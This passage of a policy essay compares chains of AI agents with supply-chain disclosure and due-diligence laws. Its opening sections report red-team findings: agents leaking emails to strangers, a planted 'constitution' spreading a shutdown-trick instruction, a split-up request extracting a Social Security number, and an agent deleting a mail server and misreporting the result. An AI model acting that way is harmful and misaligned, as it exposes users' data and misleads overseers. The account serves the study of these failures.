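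Conscience seems to have stopped many of the humans from acting dishonestly, and every extra person in a chain is another chance for someone to refuse. Replacing people with agents removes those chances. But the experiment had only one handover, and its models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. Also, people usually instruct agents in ordinary language, and in the experiment such instructions led to far less dishonesty than the dial did.

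The most effective safeguard was a strongly worded ban on cheating in the particular task, added to the user's instructions. This is awkward in a chain because P would have to foresee what C might do wrong, and A and B would have to keep the ban intact when they rewrite the instructions.

Shapira and colleagues found that agents complied with almost any request that didn't look harmful, even if it came from a stranger and did nothing for their owner. One researcher invented a deadline and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. The agent sent 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails.

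In another of their cases, a bad instruction started to spread. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" for running its chat server and kept the ability to edit the document. The researcher then added holidays, including "Agents' Security Test Day", when Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash emailed one of them to try this. It also sent the constitution to another agent unprompted. An agent that receives rules this way gets them from a fellow agent, with no sign that an attacker wrote them.

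Agents sometimes resisted. One refused to broadcast a message containing hidden instructions for other agents, after decoding it and working out its purpose. It also rejected more than 14 versions of a trick that used fake administrator commands. In another case, an agent warned a second agent that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two worked out a safer policy together. So agents can check one another. In these cases, though, they did best when the attack was obvious, which is little help with a request that looks routine. Because the study was a search for weaknesses, it doesn't measure how often agents resist or give in.

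### A task cut into parts that each look harmless

When someone asked one of these agents outright for a Social Security number in its owner's email, it refused. A researcher then asked for a list of recent emails, and then for the text and a summary of each one. The agent sent everything, including the Social Security number and a bank account number.

All those requests went to one agent, which could see the whole conversation and still missed their purpose. In a chain, a coordinator might send each request to a different specialist. Suppose someone wants to track down a former partner who has moved away to escape them. One agent looks up where the former partner works, another finds the opening hours of nearby gyms, and a third works out the likely route home. Each task is ordinary on its own. The coordinator needn't be hiding anything, because splitting up tasks is its job, and the specialists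 can't see what their answers reveal together.

Splitting a task can also leave the original question unanswered. P wanted to know whether it was safe to pay this supplier, but each agent below A was assigned only part of the vetting, and none was asked to answer P's question. A assumed that a "pass" answered it.

A coordinator that combines specialists' work depends on their reports, and Shapira and colleagues found that such reports could be wrong. When asked to monitor a file, the agent Ash started two background programs that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" Ash also deleted its owner's mail server and claimed that this had erased a secret someone had emailed to it. Another agent in the chain would have received only that claim, although the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

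It can also become unclear who should step in. The researchers told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, and the two kept talking for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process). Neither was responsible for ending the conversation. Another time, Flux mistook its own messages for those of an identical agent and began posting its source code publicly. Ash correctly identified the problem but did not intervene, and Flux recovered on its own after about six minutes.

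This looks a lot like the bystander effect, where people are less likely to help when others are around. But one incident can't show that Ash would have acted if it had been alone or in charge. To find out, researchers could give many agents the same faulty record, tell half of them that another agent will also check it, and count how many in each group notice the fault. If fewer of the agents told about another checker noticed it, adding checkers to a chain would improve safety less than it seems to.

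### When blame lands on the nearest person

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe a situation in which AI systems can do more than anyone can answer for or put right. They blame the problem of many hands, rules written for human decisions, and systems that act faster than people can intervene. They also object to the word "autonomous", because it lets a company explain a failure as the system's own behaviour even though people chose its goals and permissions.

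Blame may also fall on the wrong person, rather than on nobody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her account, a human operator can protect a technical system's reputation by taking the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but accounts that blamed pilot error omitted that years of automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying.

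Bartling and Fischbacher's results show a faint trace of the same thing. When the dictator chose the unfair split, the second player had no say but still lost 0.75 points on average, five times as much as after a fair split. Unlike most real scapegoats, however, the second player profited from the unfair split.

In the payment example, the crumple zone might be a clerk at P who had to approve the invoice. The clerk's screen showed that the supplier had passed, and the clerk clicked "approve" as usual. The crumple zone could also be a temporary worker at C who reviews a few of the specialist's answers. Medsker and Virmani argue that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on such people, including data labellers and junior staff on short contracts, whose work is invisible until something goes wrong and they are exposed to liability.

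All four companies could deny responsibility while P fires the clerk. A rule that a human must approve every payment might make this more likely, because it guarantees there is always someone to fire. The clerk could have stopped the payment, but the only reason to do so was the date on D's record, which had disappeared three handovers earlier.

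## Disclosure duties and what companies manage to find out

Disclosure duties target the kind of ignorance that led P's clerk to approve a bad payment. They require companies to publish what they know about their suppliers, and lawmakers hope that customers and investors will then reward the companies with good answers and avoid the others.

The American conflict-minerals rule is a good test of this idea because about a thousand or more companies have reported under it every year since 2014. Most still can't say where their metals come from.

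### The conflict-minerals rule, step by step

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to write a disclosure rule for companies that file reports with it. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and the first disclosures were due in 2014. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, sets out what a company has to do. For the phone brand, the steps would be:

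1. Check whether its phones need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. They do, since tantalum goes into capacitors and tin into solder. A company whose products need none of the four can stop here.
2. Make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to learn whether the metal may come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or a neighbouring country. The SEC prescribes no method, only a reasonable design and good faith.
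3. If the metal may come from one of those countries and may not be scrap, carry out due diligence. The brand has to look for the metal's source, the hands it passed through, and any benefit to armed groups.
4. File a short form every year, and add a longer conflict minerals report if the metal may still come from those countries after the due diligence.

Although the third step is called due diligence, this is still a disclosure duty. If the brand discovers that the tantalum it buys funds a militia, it must report this but can keep buying it.

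The SEC also wanted companies to label some products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In April 2014, shortly before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court ruled that forcing companies to say this violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then told companies that they could leave out such labels, and that they needed an independent audit only if they called a product "DRC conflict free". Companies therefore have to pay for an audit to make the one claim that would reassure a buyer. None of the 100 companies whose 2023 filings GAO examined made that claim, and only seven of all 1,017 filers submitted an audit.

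### What the companies found out

GAO drew those 100 filings at random, so its percentages are estimates for all filers, with a margin of error of up to ten points. About 97% of companies had made a country-of-origin inquiry and 94% had gone on to due diligence. They reported these results:

| Where the metals came from | After the inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly the DRC or a neighbour | 47% | 33% |
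| Could not determine | 33% | 62% |
| Not the DRC or a neighbour | 15% | 0% |
| Only scrap or recycled metal | 1% | 0% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

Companies seem to have become less certain as they looked harder. The answers in the middle column are preliminary. A company can give one if it has no reason to believe that its metal comes from the region, and it can easily meet that test if it knows little about its suppliers.

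Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those said they had not. Researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfering at 55% of the small gold mines and 35% of the small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Much of that gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But if any metal from those mines did reach American companies, no filer in the sample reported it.

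The first reports were worse. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed every report that more than 1,300 companies submitted. They found that 80% of the companies admitted they could not determine their minerals' country of origin, and only 1% could certify beyond reasonable doubt that they were conflict-free. Sarfaty (2015), in *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains*, compared the first reports with international guidance on due diligence and found that about 7% of companies had strong measures.

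Companies have since learned more about where their metal comes from. The share with at least a preliminary answer about origin rose from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023, according to GAO, almost entirely because more of them concluded that their metal might come from the region. In *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, the law professor Maciá sorted filings from 2014 to 2016 by how risky they would look to a reader, and found that the share of high-risk filings rose from 7.0% to 36.9%. This is probably because companies had found out who was in their supply chains, not because they had started buying from worse places. Only one company named any of a handful of uncertified smelters with links to the region in 2014, but 391 did in 2016.

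This makes the disclosures hard to judge from outside, because a company that asks more questions is likely to publish a more worrying report than a careless competitor.

### How the questions get lost

Ninety-five percent of companies gather their information by sending questionnaires to suppliers, and most use the same standard template. Each supplier is supposed to ask its own suppliers, and so on until the questions reach a smelter.

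Many companies never get the information they need. Among companies that used a survey in 2023, 42% reported that some suppliers had not replied. Some distributors refused, saying they hadn't manufactured anything. Incomplete or inaccurate answers were a problem for 43% of companies, and 66% mentioned complex supply chains or a lack of information about particular products. In electronics, a component may go back and forth between two or three factories several times before it moves on, which makes it hard to tell who had it when.

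Maciá gives examples from individual filings. The satellite company Globalstar got answers from 63 of its 66 suppliers, but 32 of them said the source was unknown. Wesco Aircraft heard from about three-quarters of 425 suppliers, and most of those couldn't tell whether their parts contained minerals from the region. Navistar, a truck maker, received lists of smelters from most of its suppliers, but the lists didn't show which smelters had supplied the metal in Navistar's parts. It decided not to publish any names.

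Navistar's difficulty is common. A supplier that buys from forty smelters can answer truthfully by listing all forty. The buyer knows only that its metal came from somewhere on the list, which may include both responsible and irresponsible smelters. Many companies in the middle of the chain also have no duty to report to the SEC, so they have less reason to find out more.

Kim and Davis found that companies were less likely to declare their products conflict-free if they operated across many countries or had large and dispersed supply chains. They suggest that by outsourcing so much, companies may have lost some of their ability to account for how their products are made. Large companies may also have been more careful about what they declared, since they have more to lose from a false statement.

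Sarfaty describes the rule itself as a form of outsourcing, because it makes listed companies regulate their suppliers. Those companies may hire consultants or have suppliers audit the tier below. The duty to investigate then passes down the chain, much as P's vetting did, and each party has its own reasons to do the job cheaply.

### Whether customers and investors reacted

Disclosure can work even if many reports are vague, as long as buyers and investors punish the companies with bad ones. To see whether investors did, Maciá compared each company's share price around the day of its first informative filing with the price predicted from the market's movements. Companies whose filings suggested a high risk of funding the conflict gained about 0.6% relative to that prediction, while those whose filings suggested a low risk lost about 0.9%.

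These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what a law that relies on market pressure needs. Maciá suggests that investors may judge a company's honesty by its filing. Because metal is so hard to trace, a company that claims a clean supply chain may look careless or untruthful, while one that admits a problem may seem more trustworthy.

Revenues followed a similar pattern. Compared with an inconclusive filing, a low-risk filing was followed by a drop in quarterly revenue equal to about a quarter of the average for such companies, and a high-risk filing by a drop of about 5%. Few customers can have read the form, so it's hard to believe that it drove them away on that scale. Maciá controlled for company, industry and season, but something else about the companies that filed low-risk reports, or about when they filed them, probably explains much of the gap.

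The Responsible Sourcing Network, a non-profit, rated some of the companies out of 100, mostly on how they investigated and responded to risk. Companies with low-risk filings scored 22 points lower, and those with high-risk filings scored 11 points higher. This supports the suspicion that many companies with nothing to report hadn't looked very hard. Companies with higher scores also had higher revenues, which Maciá takes as a sign that customers value the effort a company makes. If so, it would be better to require companies to describe their process than to declare a result they can't be sure of.

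People may also struggle to judge effort. In a survey by Chilton and Sarfaty that Maciá discusses, respondents read invented examples of the statements required by a Californian law on slavery in supply chains. Statements describing thorough checks made them more willing to buy, but even statements describing minimal efforts had a positive effect. A company could therefore benefit from publishing a statement that admits it does very little.

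### Whether violence fell

Congress wanted the rule to deprive armed groups of money and so bring peace to the eastern DRC. GAO tested whether it had, using monthly data on battles and attacks from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared territories the law was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less, before and after Congress passed the law in July 2010. The most affected territories were those in three provinces where the Congolese president banned mining for about six months from September 2010, and those with a mine on a US government map of conflict mining zones. GAO also controlled for metal prices, rainfall, earlier violence and nearby violence.

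GAO found no evidence that violence had fallen. Violence had spread in the most affected territories with gold mines, where the chance of at least one violent event in a month was on average 43% to 95% higher than before the law. It had not spread similarly around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

Armed groups may have moved to gold because it is easier to smuggle and harder to trace, and because much of it goes to buyers the American rule doesn't cover. Miners also lost work. In a 2023 study that GAO cites, the economist Jeffrey Bloem found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data. He suggests that the job losses made it easier for armed groups to recruit.

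SEC staff objected strongly, and GAO published their letter with its replies. The staff argued that the first disclosures came in 2014, so they could not have caused violence from 2010 onwards. GAO answered that companies had started to map their supply chains and write policies as soon as the law passed. This is a fair reply, but it means that GAO measured the effect of everyone's reaction to the law, not just of the published reports.

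The staff also argued that the law covered all of the eastern DRC, so there was no unaffected territory to compare with. Other events, including a rebellion by the armed group M23 in 2012 and 2013, affected some areas more than others. GAO replied that violence had followed similar trends in both sets of territories before the law, and that its main results held when it left out the years after 2016, when violence surged.

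GAO treats the president's mining ban as a response to the American law and therefore as part of the law's effect. But the SEC staff cited observers who thought that a mass rape in a mining area had prompted the ban. If they were right, some of the effect that GAO found has little to do with disclosure. GAO can't separate the ban's effect from the law's because it used the ban to decide which territories counted as most affected.

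The SEC staff pointed to some contrary evidence in a 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues, which found that conflicts in the region's mining areas fell by about 35% relative to other areas after companies began reporting. GAO set this result aside because the study combines the DRC with its neighbours and uses no data from before the law. But the study also found that conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines, which fits GAO's account of armed groups switching metals.

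After the exchange, GAO softened its wording and wrote mostly of an "association" between the rule and the spread of violence. That seems right, because the evidence that the rule made things worse is open to dispute. Hardly anything suggests that the rule brought peace, though, and experts told GAO that they would not have expected it to, because armed groups also make money from roadblocks, timber, kidnapping and taxes on farmers. For AI agents, the shift to gold may matter most. If careful companies start asking about one kind of agent, bad actors can switch to a kind that nobody asks about.

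### Costs, enforcement and the push for repeal

Before companies filed their first reports, the SEC expected them to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on compliance in the first year, and the National Association of Manufacturers expected $9 billion to $16 billion. A later estimate was much lower, though still high for reports that usually end with "could not determine". A letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cites a 2015 newspaper report estimating that companies spent $709 million and six million staff hours. Divided among about 1,300 filers, that is roughly $550,000 and 4,600 hours each, or more than two people working full-time for a year.

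The government soon lost interest in enforcing the rule. In April 2017, Michael Piwowar, then the SEC's acting chairman, said it was "difficult to conceive of a circumstance" that would favour enforcing the due diligence requirement. SEC staff announced they would not recommend action against companies that reported only on their country-of-origin inquiry. This guidance doesn't bind the SEC, but it was still in place in 2024. Some people in the industry told GAO that companies took it to mean there would be no penalties. The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, though mergers and companies leaving the stock market may also have contributed.

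Most of the remaining filers still do due diligence, even though nobody makes them. One person in the industry told GAO that the filers are afraid of losing business. Maciá's results make it unlikely that this pressure comes from shoppers or shareholders. It may come from corporate customers, who need their suppliers' answers to complete their own reports.

Some members of Congress now want to abolish the rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7085* (2026), which Bill Huizenga introduced in January 2026, would repeal section 1502. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the committee approved the bill 30 to 24 a week later. Sources disagree about whether the House then passed it. CDX Regulatory News' *U.S. Congress* (2026), dated March 19, reports that it did. But the official text from the same date shows the bill only just leaving committee, and *H.R. 7085*, a page on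 another tracker, The Lobby, lists the House vote as still pending after that.

The rule was still in force on June 2, when Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, asked President Trump to end, waive or revise it. They argue in their letter that the rule drives American companies out of central Africa and leaves the minerals to China. They quote a Rwandan minister's 2015 complaint that the rule had created an "Africa-free" market instead of a "conflict-free" one. Any duty to ask questions about a particular group of suppliers carries this risk, because the cheapest way to comply may be to stop buying from all of them. A coordinator agent that had to investigate every small or unfamiliar specialist might likewise use only agents from a few large companies.

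### Slavery statements in Britain and Australia

British law requires less. Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to companies that do business in the United Kingdom and have a yearly turnover of at least £36 million. Every year they must publish a statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains, or state that they have taken none. The board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. The Act suggests topics, such as policies, risks and staff training, but a company may leave them all out.

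An independent review for the British government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered by the Modern Slavery Act were not complying at all, even though a signed statement that they had taken no steps against slavery would have been enough. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but the Act sets no fine for failing to publish one.

Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 is stricter about what companies' statements must contain. Companies with revenue of at least A$100 million must describe their supply chains, the risks of slavery in them, what they have done about those risks, and how they judge whether it worked. The government puts the statements on a public register. But when John McMillan reviewed the Act for the Australian government in 2023, it had no fines for failing to report either, and he found no hard evidence that it had yet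 made a meaningful difference to people living in modern slavery. He recommended penalties and a duty to have a working system of due diligence. The British Parliament's human rights committee also called for mandatory due diligence in 2025.

Neither Act requires a company to name its suppliers at any tier. A clothing brand can publish an account of its training courses and its code of conduct for direct suppliers without finding out who sews its shirts. Under the American rule, companies at least face a question with a definite answer, and readers can see when a company fails to answer it.

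### The arithmetic of asking

Companies' poor results are less surprising once one counts how many questions they need answered. Suppose a buyer has ten suppliers, each of those has ten suppliers of its own, and so on for four tiers. The total is:

10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 suppliers

Suppose also that each supplier has an 80% chance of answering and that a question can reach the next tier only through a supplier that answers. The chance of getting an answer from a particular supplier in the fourth tier is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

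| Tier | Suppliers | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 64 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4,096 |

Replies from the suppliers closest to the buyer matter most, because each first-tier supplier that doesn't reply leaves the buyer without answers from the 1,110 suppliers behind it. Of the 5,904 answers missing from the fourth tier, 2,000 are missing because two direct suppliers didn't reply. A buyer with limited time should therefore start by following up with its direct suppliers, which are also the only ones it has contracts with.

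In a real supply chain, many suppliers buy from the same firms further down, so the fourth tier would have fewer than 10,000 different suppliers. But a supplier with something to hide has more reason not to answer, so the missing 59% may well include most of the problems.

The number of answers a buyer needs depends on what it wants to claim. With a reply rate of 99% at each step, it would hear from about 96% of the fourth tier, which is plenty for spotting widespread problems. But to declare the whole chain clean, it needs an answer from every supplier. Even if each of the 11,110 suppliers had a 99.99% chance of answering, the chance that all of them would answer is about one in three. This helps explain why so few companies call themselves conflict-free, and why investors might distrust those that do.

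### When agents answer the questions

Agents could remove much of this difficulty. An employee at a component maker has to find time to fill in a questionnaire, but C's specialist could answer one in seconds, at almost no cost, and ask D the same questions. The chain in the payment example also has only one agent at each tier. If each of the four answered with 99.9% probability, P would hear from D more than 99% of the time.

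But a fast reply can still be incomplete or wrong. Suppose every agent replies, but each step has a 5% chance of losing or distorting something important. After four steps, P would have a sound answer only about 81% of the time, and it wouldn't know which answers were bad. A buyer can see when a supplier has ignored a questionnaire, but an agent that has dropped a date sends back a reply that looks complete and confident.

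P could also run into Navistar's problem. If P asked where its information came from, C's agent might list all of C's data providers. The list would be accurate, but P would need to know which provider C used for this supplier and how old the record was. For the same reason, a yearly statement from C about its vetting standards would not have helped P. The useful disclosure was the record's date, which P needed before the payment went out.

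Agents have this advantage over mineral traders. P could make the date a condition of payment, and A's assistant could refuse to pay until it received the date. P would then use the answer immediately to decide whether to go ahead, instead of hoping that an investor reads about it a year later.

Automation doesn't give C or D a reason to be candid, though. An agent that can answer any question in a second will still withhold whatever its company tells it to. Smelters often keep their sources secret for commercial reasons, and C may not want B to know that it buys its records from D, because B could then buy them from D directly.

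Companies currently disclose little even about their own agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in early 2026, surveyed public information about 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. A developer can report these facts without asking anyone else. To tell P who handled its task, a company would also need information from other companies' agents, which a safety report on its own product wouldn't contain.

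## How far down the chain a duty to investigate reaches

A phone brand can satisfy the American conflict-minerals rule by reporting what it found. Under a due diligence duty, it would also have to act on those findings, and answer to somebody if it didn't. If A had such a duty towards P, it would not be enough for A to publish an honest account of how little it knows about B's specialists.

It is harder to say how far down the chain the duty should reach. A duty that covers only direct suppliers misses the mines and data agents where harm tends to begin, but one that covers everyone may require more than any company can do. Lawmakers have tried several limits since 2017. Their laws protect workers, communities and the environment rather than buyers, so none of them would get P its 40,000 euros back, but we can still test their limits on P's chain.

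### The OECD's five steps

The usual model for due diligence is a guide for companies that buy minerals from conflict areas, written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The European Commission's *Glossary of technical terms* defines due diligence as the process by which companies identify, prevent, mitigate and account for the harm they do or might do, and it lists the guide's five steps. Company A might apply them to its vetting like this:

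1. Set up management systems. A writes down what it expects from companies that vet suppliers for it, and puts someone in charge.
2. Identify and assess the risks. A works out that a vetting can pass a business that no longer exists if the record is old.
3. Respond to the risks. A asks B for the date of every record, and stops relying on B for large payments if B refuses.
4. Get an independent audit. For minerals, the auditor examines the smelter or refiner.
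5. Report every year on all of this.

Reporting comes last and describes work the company has already done. The Commission adds that neither the OECD guide nor the EU's own conflict-minerals regulation asks companies to call themselves "conflict-free". The aim is for companies to keep buying from risky regions while reducing the harm there.

The guide lets small firms adapt the steps to their size. It sets no fixed tier where the search ends, and a company is supposed to look wherever the risk is. This is sensible advice, but a court or regulator would struggle to enforce it, so the laws had to be more definite.

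### Where four laws draw the line

| Law | How far the duty reaches | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| France, duty of vigilance law (2017) | Subsidiaries, and suppliers with an established business relationship | Victims must prove that the company was at fault and that this caused the harm |
| Germany, Supply Chain Act (applied since 2023) | Direct suppliers always, others only after signs of a violation | The authority must show that the company failed to act appropriately |
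| EU, due diligence directive (applies from 2029) | Any tier, but only where severe harm is most likely | The authority must show a breach before it fines; national law decides for damages |
| United States, Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (2021) | Every tier, for any input from Xinjiang or a listed company | The importer must prove that there was no forced labour |

The French law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a plan that maps its risks and provides for regular checks on suppliers. If a company ignores a formal complaint about its plan for three months, a court can order it to comply. There is no regulator, and France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines before the law took effect. Parliament also dropped an early proposal to make companies prove that they were not at fault, so a person who sues,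 such as a garment worker in Asia, has to show what the company should have done.

In 2021, the campaign groups Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire identified 263 companies that they believed the law covered, and found no plan for 44 of them. This is some evidence about compliance, but it doesn't show what conditions in factories were like.

How far the French law reaches depends on how lasting each relationship in the chain is. P may have used A for years, and A may have a standing contract with B. But if B's coordinator picked C for this one job, B and C have no established relationship, and the law's wording would be hard to apply to C or anyone further down the chain.

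### Germany's knowledge trigger

Germany tried voluntary standards first. A 2020 survey found that fewer than a fifth of companies with more than 500 employees were meeting the government's expectations on supply-chain checks, according to the German government's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (CSR in Deutschland, 2025). The Supply Chain Act now requires such checks from companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany.

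These companies have to analyse the risks at their direct suppliers every year. A supplier is direct only if it has a contract with the company, so a factory that ships goods straight to the company's warehouse is still an indirect supplier if the company bought them through a middleman. But if the company inserts a middleman just to escape its duties, the supplier behind the middleman counts as direct. For indirect suppliers, the company generally has to act only when it has "substantiated knowledge", meaning actual indications of a possible violation. These can come from its own experience, reports about a region, a tip from the authority, or the fact that the supplier works in a high-risk sector. The company must then immediately analyse the risk and take measures to prevent or end the harm.

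BAFA, which enforces the Act, must judge a company's decisions by what was reasonable at the time, so it cannot fine a company just because harm occurred. Victims cannot claim damages for a breach of the Act, though they may have a claim under other laws.

According to a Bundestag document, BAFA carried out 851 checks on its own initiative in 2024, received 290 complaints, and rated the large majority of the companies it checked as good or very good. Enforcement has since weakened. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) reports that the economics ministry told BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* cites ministry figures showing that by August 2026, BAFA had filled 83 of the 101 posts in its supply-chain department, and only 38 of those staff worked on supply-chain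 checks.

The governing parties agreed in July 2026 to adopt the EU's narrower rules without additions. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) describes the result in its headline as a law for 150 companies. The law's details were still open in November, when the campaigner Otten (2026), in *JETZT*, urged readers to write to the justice minister about companies' liability.

The clearest measured effect of the Act is that buyers leave riskier suppliers. *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* uses customs data to track unlisted importers before and after a surprise release of information about the coming law. After the release, these firms were 3.5 percentage points less likely to buy a product from a country where the industry making it had elevated environmental, social or governance risks. They seem to have dropped these suppliers instead of helping them improve, which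 may leave the workers there no better off.

There are also encouraging examples. *'Effective' German supply chain law under threat from new proposals* (Singsit, 2026) describes a report by the non-profits Germanwatch and Misereor, which says that truck drivers in Germany have pursued wage claims and Turkish unions have used the law to enforce freedom of association. These cases don't show how often the law helps, and Just Style reports that the German Institute for Human Rights found a lack of scientific research on such outcomes. Von Heyden et al. call research on how companies adapt to these duties fragmented, with most studies still about the older American and British laws.

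### The EU directive after the cuts

The EU adopted a broader duty in 2024, then cut it back before it applied to anyone. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), part of a package called Omnibus I, made the cuts and has been in force since March 2026.

| | 2024 version | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
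| Deadline for national laws | July 2026, later moved to July 2027 | 26 July 2028 |
| Last resort with a harmful supplier | End the relationship | Suspend it |
| Highest possible fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' claims for damages | EU-wide rule | Each country decides |

The directive covers non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. Companies must comply from 26 July 2029, and their first annual reports will cover financial years starting in 2030 or later. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) says the new thresholds may remove 70% of the companies previously covered.

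A company first uses information already reasonably available to it to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. The directive's preamble says this will normally rule out asking business partners anything. The company then examines those areas in depth, and may question a partner if it needs to. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask only for what it can't reasonably find out another way.

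When several partners could supply the same information, the company should, where reasonable, ask the one where the harm is most likely. It can therefore question a fourth-tier supplier directly, which would avoid many of the losses that occur when suppliers relay questionnaires. But the company may start with its direct partners if the risks are equally likely or severe in several areas. It does not face a penalty for missing a harm if it took appropriate steps.

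Nobody can yet say whether the directive works. It prevents member states from imposing stricter general duties to search for harm, but they can write rules for specific products, services or situations to protect people or the environment. A government might be able to use this exception for agents that handle sensitive personal data, for instance.

### The American presumption

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act reverses the burden of proof. Since June 2022, US customs officers have had to presume that forced labour went into any product made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live, or made by a company on a government list. The product can't enter the country unless the importer shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour was used. Importers can also argue that the presumption doesn't apply because nothing in the product came from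 Xinjiang or a listed company. To show this, they may have to document every input back to the raw material.

Under this law, an importer that doesn't know its fourth-tier suppliers can't produce the papers needed to release its goods, so ignorance doesn't help it. The law also sets no minimum amount, so a small quantity of Xinjiang cotton is enough to stop a shirt.

By August 2025, customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments, worth about $3.7 billion, for checks. These figures show that the law affects importers, but they do not measure whether fewer people in Xinjiang are in forced labour. In *Over-Exposed* (2023), a report on the solar industry, Alan Crawford and Laura Murphy found that some manufacturers had set up separate production lines free of Xinjiang material for American customers, while still using that material in products for other customers. The law's effect on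 where goods were sent was therefore clearer than its effect on how the manufacturers behaved overall.

### Whether A gains by not asking who C is

Suppose A had the German duty, but for bad vetting instead of human rights violations. A must examine B every year because they have a contract, but it has to look at C and D only if it has signs of a problem there. A trade magazine then reports that C's specialist often accepts outdated records. A has to act on the report if it has a list of the companies behind B. If it never asked for one, it might read the report without realising that it is a customer of C.

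Some invented numbers show how strong the temptation could be. Suppose the list costs A 100 euros to get and has a one in twenty chance of revealing a problem, which would cost 20,000 euros to deal with. If A doesn't ask, outsiders alert it to one such problem in ten.

expected cost of asking = 100 + (1/20 × 20,000) = 1,100 euros

expected cost of not asking = 1/20 × 1/10 × 20,000 = 100 euros

A saves 1,000 euros by not asking. If an inspector catches one in fifty companies that don't ask, the fine has to be above 50,000 euros before asking is cheaper. With an enforcement office as short-staffed as BAFA's, the chance of getting caught could be much lower and the necessary fine much higher. This calculation leaves out the loss from a bad vetting because A's terms put that loss on P. If A had to bear it, A might want the list even without a fine.

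The actual German rule demands more of A than this. A high-risk sector can count as an indication, so A might have to look at C simply because identity checks are known to rely on stale records. A must also check whether B properly handles the risks in its own chain, and A needs a complaints procedure that outsiders can use to report problems further down.

Complaints work only if people know where to send them. Members of the Bundestag who questioned the government pointed out that companies don't have to reveal their suppliers, so many workers don't know which German firm they are producing for or whether the Act covers it. Someone harmed by D's outdated records would have the same trouble finding A.

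The knowledge trigger therefore rewards A for not learning names, though it doesn't excuse A for ignoring a well-known type of risk. Lawmakers could fix much of this by making the list compulsory, so that A has to ask B whom it uses before any suspicion arises. The EU's first stage discourages questions, so it doesn't help with this, but it does direct A to risky kinds of work even when A can't name the companies doing it.

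### The burden on small firms

A simple alternative would be to make every company in the chain investigate its own suppliers. In *Due diligence*, a German Economic Institute report, Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan (2024) object that companies can barely trace the whole chain behind a complex product. They want monitoring duties to stop at direct suppliers.

These laws can burden small firms that have no duty of their own, because their customers send them questions. If C sells to 200 coordinators and each sends a yearly questionnaire that takes three hours, answering them takes C 600 hours a year, or about a third of one employee's working time. The EU's limits on questioning companies with fewer than 5,000 employees are meant to prevent this. The directive also lets companies get information through industry initiatives, so C could answer once for all its customers.

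For companies that run AI agents, however, the number of employees is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. D could have six employees and a data agent that answers a million queries a day. A law that exempted D for being small would leave out the company whose mistakes spread furthest. A better threshold would be the number of queries, or the amount of money that depends on the answers.

Answering a question about one's own work also costs much less than investigating someone else's. Once D has programmed its agent to send the date with every record, sending each date costs almost nothing. Lawmakers could therefore require every company in a chain to pass on a few such facts, and require only the larger ones to look for problems.

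### Rules for chains of digital services

Some European rules for digital services already extend beyond a company's direct suppliers. The best known is Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies when one company, the "processor", handles personal data on behalf of another, the "controller".

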